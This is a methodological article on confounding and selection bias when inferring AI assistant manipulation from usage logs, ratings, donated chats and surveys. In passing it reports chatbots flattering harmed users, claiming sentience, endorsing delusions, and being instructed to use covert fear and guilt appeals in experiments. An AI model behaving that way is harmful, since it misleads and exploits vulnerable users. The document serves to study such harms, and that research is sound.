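# Selection bias and confounding when inferring AI manipulation from observational usage data

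## What usage data record and what a claim of manipulation requires

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of how people use them, which researchers search for signs that the assistants manipulate their users. The records are observational. Nobody assigned the users to a model, a topic or a number of hours, so people who use an assistant differently tend to differ in other ways too. This allows confounding, in which an outside factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and selection bias, in which entry into the data, or staying in it, depends on the things under study. Either problem can make an assistant look manipulative when it isn't, or hide manipulation that does occur.

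Suppose a company reports that the share of conversations its software flags for manipulation doubled after a new model came out. The new model may manipulate more, but the increase could also have other causes. The release may have attracted new users, or existing users may have started asking about personal problems rather than work. Users may have become more willing to confide, and those whom the old model annoyed may have left. The company may have changed the flagging software, or the release may have fallen in a month when people were unhappier for unrelated reasons. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

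In a similar real case, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a rise in worrying patterns over a year of user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, but declined to attribute the rise to any model version.

### What the records hold and what they leave out

Usage data here means conversations, the labels classifiers give them, ratings, time spent, and surveys linked to any of these.

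A conversation log records what the user and the model wrote. A user might ask for a message ending her relationship, receive one and type "perfect". The log doesn't show whether she sent it, whether she had made up her mind the week before, or whether her sister had already advised her to end the relationship. It also doesn't show why the model wrote what it did.

Labels add a judgement to the log, usually made by another language model following a written rubric. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe, and over 95 per cent of its grades fell within one step of a human's. This is a loose standard, because it counts a mild grade and a moderate grade as agreeing. Their classifier for users who treat the assistant as an authority also flagged users who did the reverse and required the assistant to call them "Master".

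A rating in usage data applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Time spent is an even cruder measure, because it doesn't distinguish an hour of useful work from an hour of being misled into continuing. Surveys can cover life outside the chat, but they depend on people's own accounts of what influenced them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may be mistaken about how a system affects them, and that asking whether it changed them can nudge them towards saying yes.

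Usage data also often don't link one conversation to the next. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues judged each chat on its own, so a belief that hardened over forty evenings appears as forty separate chats. Public collections are also limited. According to *RAW* (2026), a paper on measuring the effects of refusals in chat logs, the WildChat collection identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, and the LMSYS collection has no user identifier. This matters because much of the data comes from repeat visitors. In the largest group of conversations that *RAW* examines, 92.9 per cent of 36,410 came from an address that appeared more than once. One apparently positive effect in the paper became indistinguishable from zero when the comparison was between different users, although the matched prompts were then less alike and the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

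### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly miss. Requiring trickery excludes peer pressure. If any non-rational influence counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview, and that seems implausible.

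Research on AI tends to emphasise one element of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind emphasise deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

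Manipulation here means influence on a user's beliefs, feelings or choices that exploits or bypasses their judgement and serves something other than their interest, such as approval or continued use. It does not require concealment, so an assistant that guilt-trips a user into staying online qualifies. It also does not require intent, because intent is hard to establish for a language model. Carroll and colleagues review attempts to define intent for AI systems and find that some of the leading definitions require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which nobody can readily determine for a language model. They also see a drawback in dropping intent, since a system that does something covert and harmful once, by accident, starts to look like a manipulator.

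The purpose the influence serves is easier to investigate, because the assistant's training gives a clue. Companies have commonly trained assistants partly on human approval. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward whatever wins approval, including an authoritative tone that leads raters to accept wrong answers.

The definition is narrower than ordinary usage in that it excludes manipulation that benefits its target, though such manipulation may still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that manipulation can benefit its target, as when a friend plays on a woman's emotions to keep her from returning to an abusive partner.

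Even so, a transcript lacks much of what a claim of manipulation requires. Supporting the claim means establishing whether the reply influenced the user through their judgement or bypassed it, and what was in the user's interest. If the claim includes harm, it also requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite an account on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, and they warn against using her earlier self as the baseline. People often change their minds without anyone manipulating them.

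### Potential and occurrence

For this reason, researchers who read transcripts mostly measure something weaker than manipulation. Sharma and colleagues studied "disempowerment", meaning that a user ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Disempowerment overlaps with manipulation, but users can also bring it on themselves by handing over their decisions. Because values and later actions rarely appear in a chat, they separate the *potential* for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. A doctor, for example, controls the prescriptions and most of what a patient understands about his illness, so the potential for harm is there at every appointment. Whether harm occurs depends on how she uses that control.

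In about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent. Markers that such distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048 per cent. Markers that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The typical marker was regret, as when a user sends a message the assistant drafted and comes back to say "it wasn't me". The search for markers also covered conversations with only moderate potential, so the ratio of 0.048 to 0.076 does not show that most severe cases led to actual distortion.

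Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. Most users whose chats showed distorted beliefs expressed continued belief, not regret, and a completely successful manipulation would leave the user satisfied. But the markers can also overcount, because a user who thanks the assistant for opening her eyes may have already held the same belief before the conversation. The figures are a lower bound only if the conversations caused what the markers record, and no single transcript can establish that.

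### Three causal questions

The question of whether the assistant manipulates people combines three questions that need different evidence. Suppose a user suspects that her partner is lying to her.

- **Behaviour change:** does one model version act differently from another towards the same users and requests? For example, does the new version call her partner a narcissist more often than the old one did, given the same message?
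- **Effect of behaviour:** does a given way of responding change what users believe, feel or do? For example, does hearing that he is a narcissist make her more likely to leave him than a more careful reply would have?
- **Effect of use:** does using an assistant, or using it more, change users, whatever the reason? For example, does talking to it every night lead her to see less of her friends, even if every reply is beyond reproach?

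Evidence that a model uses more manipulative tactics does not establish that it has a greater effect on people. In nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 participants either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side of an issue, or read static cards that leaned the same way. For some of the conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the public policy experiments, where the researchers counted these tactics, the model used them in 30.3 per cent of responses with that instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Yet the two conversation groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to act on them.

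This does not prove that the tactics are harmless, because the study compared more of them with fewer and had no group that talked to a model free of them. In finance, using more of the tactics did strengthen existing beliefs in more people. Still, someone who saw only the jump from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent would have wrongly predicted a large effect on policy views.

The same experiments show why an effect of use is weak evidence of manipulation. On public policy, both groups that talked with the model shifted more than the people who read cards. But a conversation can move someone with good arguments or simply by holding their attention, and the outcome measures counted any shift towards the model's side, however the model produced it. An average effect of zero does not rule out manipulation either, because an assistant's replies may harm some users while helping others by as much.

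### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians have a notation for what is missing in all this. Let Y be the outcome of interest, say whether a user ends her relationship within a month (1 if she does, 0 if not). Write Y(new) for what happens if she talks to the new model, and Y(old) for what happens if the same person, in the same month, talks to the old one. The effect of the new model on her is

Y(new) − Y(old).

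She talks to only one of them, so we can observe only one of the two values. The two values are her *potential outcomes*, and the unobserved one is the counterfactual.

Averages over many users help, but only if the groups are alike. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people on the new model end their relationships, against 20 per cent of those on the old one. The gap of ten points splits exactly into two parts:

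observed gap = (average of Y(new) − Y(old) among the new model's users) + (average Y(old) among the new model's users − average Y(old) among the old model's users)

The first bracketed term is the effect of the new model on the people who used it. The second is the difference that would have existed between the groups even if everyone had stayed on the old model. If 28 per cent of the new model's users would have broken up even with the old one, the new model accounts for two points of the ten-point gap and the make-up of the groups accounts for eight. If the figure is 20 per cent, the model accounts for all ten. If it is 35 per cent, the new model lowers its users' breakup rate by five points, even though they break up more often than the old model's users. Usage logs can't provide this figure directly, however many there are, so it has to come from a study design or an assumption.

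The same notation works for the other questions, which compare Y(flattering reply) with Y(plain reply), or Y(use) with Y(no use). Behaviour change is a partial exception. If the outcome is the model's next response rather than something in the user's life, a researcher can send the same message to both versions and see both answers. This stops working a turn later, because the user would have replied differently to each answer.

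### Confounders, colliders and selection

A causal diagram makes it easier to see where differences between the groups arise. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a diagram as a picture of how the data came about, in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from cause to effect.

A confounder sends arrows to both the supposed cause and the outcome:

asks the assistant about an ex ← recent breakup → sends angry messages

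In the logs, people who ask about an ex also send more angry messages. The two are correlated even if the assistant's advice has no effect, because the breakup causes both. Researchers can control for this confounder by comparing people who share the same value of it, in this case people who have all just been through a breakup, but only if someone recorded the breakup.

With a collider the arrows point the other way, from two variables into one. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* has a homely example:

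ear infection → visit to an ear, nose and throat clinic ← throat infection

Suppose ear and throat infections are unrelated in the general population. They will still be related among the clinic's patients, because a patient without an ear infection is more likely to have come for a throat infection. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to control for a confounder can create bias, but so can controlling for a collider. Adding every available variable to a regression therefore doesn't protect against bias.

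Selection bias, in the same account, is what happens when the collider is presence in the data. For instance:

flattering reply → user rates the chat ← user acts on the advice

Imagine 1,000 chats, half of them flattering. Users act on the advice in half the chats, whether or not it came with flattery, so there are 250 chats of each combination. Suppose people leave a rating only if the reply flattered them or they acted on it. The 250 chats with neither go unrated. Among the rated chats, users acted on the advice in 250 of the 500 flattering ones and in all 250 of the others. Flattery appears to make people less likely to follow advice, though it has no effect. If flattery actually made people more likely to follow advice, this kind of selection could hide the effect. A researcher who has only rated chats has controlled for the collider without deciding to, and *Causal Inference in Clinical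 Research* stresses that the problem can persist even after every confounder has been dealt with.

### What a coin toss does

Random assignment removes the arrows into the supposed cause. If a coin toss decides who gets the new model, neither a breakup nor curiosity about new software can influence who gets it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have had the same average Y(old), so the last bracketed term in the equation above is zero. A major advantage of randomised trials is that this holds even for unmeasured confounders. However, random assignment does not prevent bias from people dropping out afterwards.

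Randomly assigning people to a chatbot does not randomise the conversations they have with it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so their own behaviour makes their conversations quite different. The trial identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but identifying the effect of the incivility each person actually encountered requires further assumptions.

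Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. These appeals may backfire, or the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting persuasion. Randomization at the start of the chat cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A quasi-experiment relies on an event that divided people into groups roughly as a coin flip would. A release date or a staged version rollout, for example, can move people from one model to another for reasons unrelated to their troubles, and the researcher then treats those on either side of the switch as comparable. Because the groups weren't randomized, someone has to argue that they are comparable, and that argument is weaker if the release came with a publicity campaign that brought in new users, or if people could choose to switch back.

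## Who enters the data: ratings, donated chats and public posts

Researchers never see most conversations with AI assistants. The ones they do see usually reach them because somebody clicked a rating button, donated a chat history, used a free public chatbot, wrote a post or reported harm. Each route over-represents some users and conversations.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Few users rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6 per cent of roughly 36,000 turns, and in 2 per cent of their conversations.

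It isn't obvious whether happy or unhappy users dominate such a small group. Of the 563,612 rated Claude interactions that Sharma and colleagues examined, 79.8 per cent had a thumbs up. But when users react in the chat itself, negative feedback is frequent in later turns and positive feedback is rare, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which labels such reactions in the WildChat and LMSYS collections. One likely reason is that dissatisfied users have to type a correction to get what they want, whereas satisfied users can leave.

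A user who gives no feedback may still approve of the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a response but doesn't copy it. Some responses are also more likely than others to prompt any reaction.

Differences in who leaves feedback can greatly distort ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a simulation in which 62.5 per cent of responses are good and dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones. If the ten-to-one ratio applied to every topic, about 14 per cent of the ratings would be positive.

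Even a constant bias can distort trends, because the share of rated conversations that look manipulative also depends on what else people rate. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations in each of two periods, and 100 conversations in each period carry manipulation potential. Users rate 10 per cent of those, 20 per cent of conversations in which the assistant fails at the task, and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Between the periods the assistant becomes more capable, and its failures fall from 300 to 100.

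| Type of conversation | First period: all | First period: rated | Second period: all | Second period: rated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulation potential | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Capability failure | 300 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 9,600 | 96 | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 166 | 10,000 | 128 |

The share of rated conversations with manipulation potential rises from 6.0 per cent (10 of 166) to 7.8 per cent (10 of 128), although nothing about manipulation changed. Both figures are far above the true rate of 1 per cent.

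Even if capability failures disappeared, this mechanism would raise the share only to 9.2 per cent, so a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent would need some further explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest the same mechanism as one possible contributor to the rise in their rated data. They drew an equal number of rated conversations, about 42,857, from each full month, so we can't tell from their sample whether the total number of ratings fell, which would have been a useful clue.

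### Whether approval shows preference

Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than rated conversations in general. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Among conversations with markers that the distortion had actually occurred, approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had made value judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values. These differences partly reflect how the conversations were labelled. The typical marker of a distorted action is regret, so a low rating is unsurprising, whereas a user who thanks the assistant for showing her the truth is likely to click thumbs up.

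Conversations flagged as disempowering can get higher approval than ordinary ones even if users are no more satisfied with them, so higher approval doesn't show that users prefer disempowering responses. Suppose there are 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and 700 users in each group are satisfied. If 2 per cent of users in the ordinary group leave a rating, whether or not they are satisfied, they give 14 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, or 70 per cent approval. In the flagged group, suppose 2 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, but 6 per cent of satisfied users do because they are grateful for emotional support. That gives 42 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, or 87.5 per cent approval.

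Ratings also cover whole conversations. Someone may approve of a long conversation because the assistant helped her through a bad evening, even though one reply called her sister toxic. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across subject areas, so topic alone is less likely to explain the result. But within the same subject area, people who ask to be told what to do may be more likely to approve of any answer than people who ask for options.

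A better test would offer the same user different replies to the same message. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test using a preference model, which scores replies to help train an assistant. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring replies. These were neither much more nor much less likely to be disempowering. Unlike the ratings, this comparison holds the request fixed. However, the preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result is weak evidence of what users themselves would choose.

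The approval result is therefore weak evidence of what users in general prefer, but better evidence of the incentives that ratings create. If a company trains its assistant on thumbs ratings, and the people who leave them reward flattery, the assistant may learn to flatter even if the majority who leave no ratings dislike it.

### Donated histories

Donated histories avoid some of these problems, because a donor can hand over months of conversations, including many they would never have rated. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories. The paper calls this a convenience sample, and it includes only crowdworkers who were willing to share their chats for money.

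Many people asked to donate their chats refuse or drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 people finished and donated their ChatGPT histories. A follow-up yielded 425 histories, or about 15 per cent of the original group. To be eligible, people had to use ChatGPT at least weekly and have completed more than ten studies on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. The weekly-use requirement excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and stopped because they found it creepy.

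Even within a single app, users who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personas, and 237 of them, about one in five, donated chats. The donated chats would understate how much users confide in the app if those who confide most are too embarrassed to share, and overstate it if the most attached users are the keenest to take part.

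Because the survey also covered the people who didn't donate, researchers can compare them with the donors. This comparison isn't possible in a study that advertises for chat logs and collects data only from donors.

### Public chat collections

Much academic work relies on WildChat. Its creators offered free access to GPT models through the website Hugging Face to people who agreed to let their conversations be shared. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the offer may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people who wanted to test the models with explicit or prohibited requests. The users are anonymous, so researchers cannot check whether it did.

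A few sources can also supply much of the collection. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million WildChat users, nearly 95 per cent of whom have a single conversation. But *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) identifies over 200,000 near-identical transcripts, about one in sixteen of the 3.2 million conversations in the public version, that probably came from someone running an automated agent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports bulk use, with the same template repeated for tasks such as translation. Scripts have no emotions to manipulate, so including these transcripts in the denominator makes manipulation look rarer among people than it is.

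According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), WildChat originally held about 4.8 million conversations, and a toxicity filter reduced the public version to 3.2 million. Such a filter may remove abusive conversations but keep politely manipulative ones.

Other datasets contain only chats that users chose to publish. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations from public links on five platforms and warns that users probably share what they consider appropriate or valuable. A person who feels foolish about having followed bad advice has little reason to publish the conversation, while someone who believes the assistant has revealed a cosmic secret may be eager to share it.

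### Forum posts and app reviews

People on Reddit write about what they think is worth mentioning. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about applications such as programming became less common over the three years, and the researchers interpret this partly as a sign that such uses had become routine. People can therefore post less about an activity while doing it more.

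Posts about emotional attachment and using ChatGPT as a therapist, by contrast, increased from soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. By OpenAI's own count, only 1.9 per cent of messages concern companionship and social-emotional issues. Both findings can be true, because a rare experience can prompt many posts. Reddit's users also skew young, male, white and educated, so even an accurate count of their concerns would not describe ChatGPT's users as a whole.

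The forum is more useful as an early warning, which doesn't have to measure how common a problem is as long as somebody investigates it. Dai and colleagues show that their monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

App reviews lean towards people with strong opinions, and researchers sometimes narrow the sample further. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI but drew their themes from the 53,927 with one or two stars. Most of the recurring complaints were about problems such as content filters, login failures and advertising, while a smaller group mentioned addiction or mental health. Selecting low ratings is a reasonable way to study dissatisfaction but a poor way to look for successful manipulation, because a user may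 well give the app five stars if it has convinced her that it loves her.

### Cases recruited because harm occurred

Some researchers select people because their chatbot use reportedly harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who described their chatbot use as psychologically harmful, or whose families did. They found participants through a survey, a support organisation called the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions and labelled the remaining 391,562 messages with the help of a language model.

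The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages to these 19 users, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. The researchers sampled on the outcome, meaning that they selected people because they had already come to harm. Estimating the risk would require data on how often people come to harm when chatbots talk to them this way, which this sample can't provide. If chatbots flatter everybody in 70 per cent of messages, then finding the same percentage among these users is no evidence that flattery contributed to their delusions.

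GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the chats, but we can't conclude that it is more dangerous than its rivals unless unharmed users with similar habits used it less. Every log contains signs of delusion because the researchers removed those that didn't, so this can't be counted as a finding.

A comparison group would help. Researchers could collect logs in the same way from similar people who came to no harm and check whether flattery was less common in those logs. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It can show an association between flattery and harm, but not how common the harm is, because the researchers decide how many cases to recruit. Confounding would still be a problem.

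Moore and colleagues' logs show that chatbots have endorsed delusions and sometimes encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. A single authentic log is enough to show that this can happen, but the researchers don't claim to have established prevalence or causation. The collection probably omits an important group, people who still believe what the chatbot told them and whose families haven't noticed.

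### Weighting the sample, or drawing a better one

If researchers know how likely each conversation was to enter the sample, they can undo the selection. The method is inverse-probability weighting, and the weight is simple:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of entering the sample

In the rating example, a conversation with manipulation potential had a 10 per cent chance of being rated, so each rated one represents 10. Each rated capability failure represents 5, and each rated ordinary conversation represents 100. The weighted totals, in that order, are 100, 300 and 9,600 for the first period and 100, 100 and 9,800 for the second. Conversations with manipulation potential make up 1 per cent of the total in both periods, so weighting removes the false increase.

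The example supplied the probabilities needed for the calculation, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, which requires information about unrated conversations. A company may have that information for current traffic, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used ratings for their historical analysis. With Reddit posts, outsiders don't even have a list of the people who could have posted.

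Weighting also requires every relevant kind of conversation to have some chance of entering the data. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 conversations with manipulation potential the user notices that something is wrong, and 20 per cent of these users leave a rating. The other 50 users notice nothing and never rate. The overall rating rate is still 10 per cent, so the weighted total is still 100, but all ten rated conversations come from users who noticed. A researcher would wrongly conclude that all 100 users noticed, although only half did.

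More generally, among conversations that look alike to the researcher, entry into the data must not depend on the outcome under study. Satisfaction violates this condition whenever it affects who rates. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* addresses this case with methods that group similar prompts and estimate satisfaction within each group. In the main simulation, nearly half of the 20,000 interactions fitted no group and had to be dropped. Anyone can check the estimates against the simulation's true satisfaction rate, which is unknown in real usage data.

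Even when the rating probabilities are accurate, small ones make the estimates unstable. If one rated conversation represents 100, a few unusual conversations or classifier errors can change the result substantially.

Estimating how common something is therefore requires a random sample of all traffic when entry into the data depends on unrecorded factors, or when some users never enter at all. Sharma and colleagues based their main prevalence estimates on such a sample of 1.5 million conversations, but it covered only one assistant and one week. Their screening software also removed conversations before the detailed grading, and in validation it kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant ones.

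A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users. If 90 people chat once a week and 10 people chat 90 times a week, those 10 produce 900 of the 990 conversations, so the sample would consist mostly of their chats. To learn what share of users has encountered manipulation, a company has to sample users at random and then examine their conversations. Even that sample would miss anyone who had already stopped using the service.

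## Vulnerable people's self-selection into heavy use

A random sample of users avoids the errors that come from ratings and donations, but the heavy users in it still chose to use the assistant heavily. People who are lonely, ill or isolated have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot. They are also more likely to be depressed a month later, whether or not they talk to one. Heavy users can therefore be worse off than light users even if the assistant has no effect on them.

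Some people say they use AI because they are distressed. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an online survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, found in October 2025 that about 35 per cent used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. About 5.5 per cent regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with these tools.

However, heavy users aren't always the more vulnerable people. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and found that married and better-off people were more positive about using AI for support, on measures that included how much they used it. These people tend to be less depressed than average, so having them among heavy users would make heavy use look healthier than it is.

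### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a researcher compares daily users with everyone else but has no record of who was vulnerable beforehand. In words, the comparison gives:

observed gap = effect of use + (effect of vulnerability on the outcome × difference in the share of vulnerable people between the two groups)

In symbols, let Y be the outcome, D daily use (1 or 0) and U vulnerability (1 or 0), and suppose that

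Y = α + τD + γU + ε,

where τ is the effect of use, γ is the effect of vulnerability and ε is everything else, unrelated to D and U. A regression of Y on D alone then gives, on average,

τ + γδ,

where δ is the share of vulnerable people among daily users minus their share among everyone else. The error, γδ, disappears only if vulnerability doesn't affect the outcome or is equally common in both groups. If the researcher adjusts for age and income, γ and δ describe the differences that remain among people of the same age and income.

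### Daily use and depression

The best-known survey on the subject, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*), covered 20,847 people from opt-in internet panels in April and May 2025. About 10 per cent used AI daily. On a standard nine-question scale, 32.0 per cent of daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9 per cent of everyone else. After adjustment, the odds of at least moderate depression were 1.29 times as high among daily users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

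Daily users' odds of depression, meaning the number who have it divided by the number who don't, were 30 per cent higher. HealthDay (2026) reported this as a 30 per cent higher risk, but by the raw percentages, daily users' risk was about 24 per cent higher.

Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, suburb or rural area. Also adjusting for social media use made little difference. They did not adjust for earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they name as a possible confounder, and they consider the results equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

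Selection could easily produce such a result, as a hypothetical population of 10,000 adults shows. A fifth of them are vulnerable, and using AI has no effect on anyone. Among the vulnerable, 14 per cent use AI daily and 60 per cent are depressed, compared with 9 per cent and 10 per cent of the others.

| Group | Daily users | Depressed daily users | Other people | Depressed other people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
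| Vulnerable | 280 | 168 | 1,720 | 1,032 |
| Not vulnerable | 720 | 72 | 7,280 | 728 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 (24.0%) | 9,000 | 1,760 (19.6%) |

The odds of depression are 240 to 760 among daily users and 1,760 to 7,240 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 1.30. Vulnerability raises the rate of depression by 50 percentage points, and the share of vulnerable people is 8.9 points higher among daily users (28.0 against 19.1 per cent). By the omitted-variable formula, multiplying these two figures gives a bias of 4.4 points, which is the whole difference in depression rates between daily users (24.0 per cent) and the rest (19.6 per cent). A researcher who had recorded vulnerability could compare daily users with the rest separately among vulnerable and non-vulnerable people, and would find an odds ratio of exactly 1 in each group.

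The example shows only that selection could produce the association, but two of the survey's findings bear on whether it did. First, personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, while use for work or school was not. This could be because people bring their troubles to personal chats, or because personal chats do harm. Second, people who used AI several times a day had no more symptoms than people who used it once a day. If harm increased with use, they should have had more. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the heaviest users may include many people who use AI for work.

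*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (coefficient 0.039), as did students who used it for programming (0.057). Programming help seems unlikely to cause depressive symptoms. Students who program probably differ from those who don't, and the same could be true of students who want company.

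### How strong a confounder would have to be

Epidemiologists use a number called the E-value to express how much confounding it would take to explain an association away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

An odds ratio overstates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, so a common shortcut is to take its square root before calculating the E-value. The square root of 1.30 is 1.14, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. A confounder could explain the association only if it were at least 1.5 times as common among daily users as among others and made depression at least 1.5 times as likely, or if one of these ratios were lower and the other higher. In the invented population, vulnerability is slightly under 1.5 times as common among daily users but makes depression six times as likely. At the lower end of the survey's confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15,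 the E-value falls to about 1.35.

These are low thresholds. People with a history of depression, for instance, are much more likely to be depressed now, and such a history could plausibly be more common among people who use AI every day.

But a low E-value doesn't show that such a confounder exists or that use is harmless. A confounder that just reaches 1.5 on both counts would be enough only in the extreme case where every daily user had the trait, so a trait found in a fifth of people would have to be considerably stronger. The square-root shortcut is also rough. The actual risk ratio in the invented population is 1.23, which gives an E-value of 1.75 under the full formula. The E-value also leaves out other sources of error, such as who joins an internet panel.

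Researchers can often learn more by putting plausible numbers into the omitted-variable formula. The survey by Perlis and colleagues found a raw gap in depression of 6.1 percentage points. If vulnerability raises the rate of depression by 50 percentage points, selection could account for the whole gap only if the share of vulnerable people were about 12 percentage points higher among daily users. Researchers can check that figure against a survey that measures both vulnerability and use. This is a sensitivity analysis, a test of how a conclusion changes under different assumptions about unmeasured factors.

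### Companionship and isolation

Research on AI companions has come closer to measuring vulnerability itself. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that Character.AI users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48). More intense use overall was associated with higher well-being (0.27). Each estimate adjusts for the other and for age, gender, relationship status and time on the app.

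The estimates linking companionship use to lower well-being do not adjust for the number of friends and relatives a user could confide in. Users with fewer confidants were more likely to seek companionship from the app and more willing to disclose personal matters to it, and this self-selection could produce that link. In a separate model that included the number of confidants, the companionship coefficient shrank to −0.22. That model left out intensity of use, so the number of confidants may not account for the whole change. The well-being score included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, on which isolated people would score poorly with or without a chatbot.

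The donated chats show a similar association, but donors had lower well-being and disclosed more than users who kept their chats private, according to the supplement to the published paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Zhang and colleagues corrected for who donated, but they predicted donation from time on the app, gender, age and relationship status, and left out well-being and disclosure.

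Zhang and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation, but PhillyVoice suggests a causal effect in its headline, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).

European surveys show the same pattern. *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. Between 9 and 18 per cent used "chatbot friends" such as Replika. Users reported more psychological distress than non-users in all six countries and more loneliness in four. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a similar result for loneliness among nearly 3,300 people in Germany.

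Agreement between countries makes a chance finding less likely, but it doesn't remove confounding, because distressed people may seek out chatbots in Finland for the same reasons as in Italy. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* that the researchers controlled for background variables. The survey recorded age, gender, income and relationship status, among other things, but it measured distress only after people had started using chatbots. Iina Savolainen, one of the researchers, told Dolan that use may be a response to emotional or social difficulties. The survey offers little support for the simplest version of that account, that people use chatbots because they see few others, since in every country how often people met others face to face was unrelated to use.

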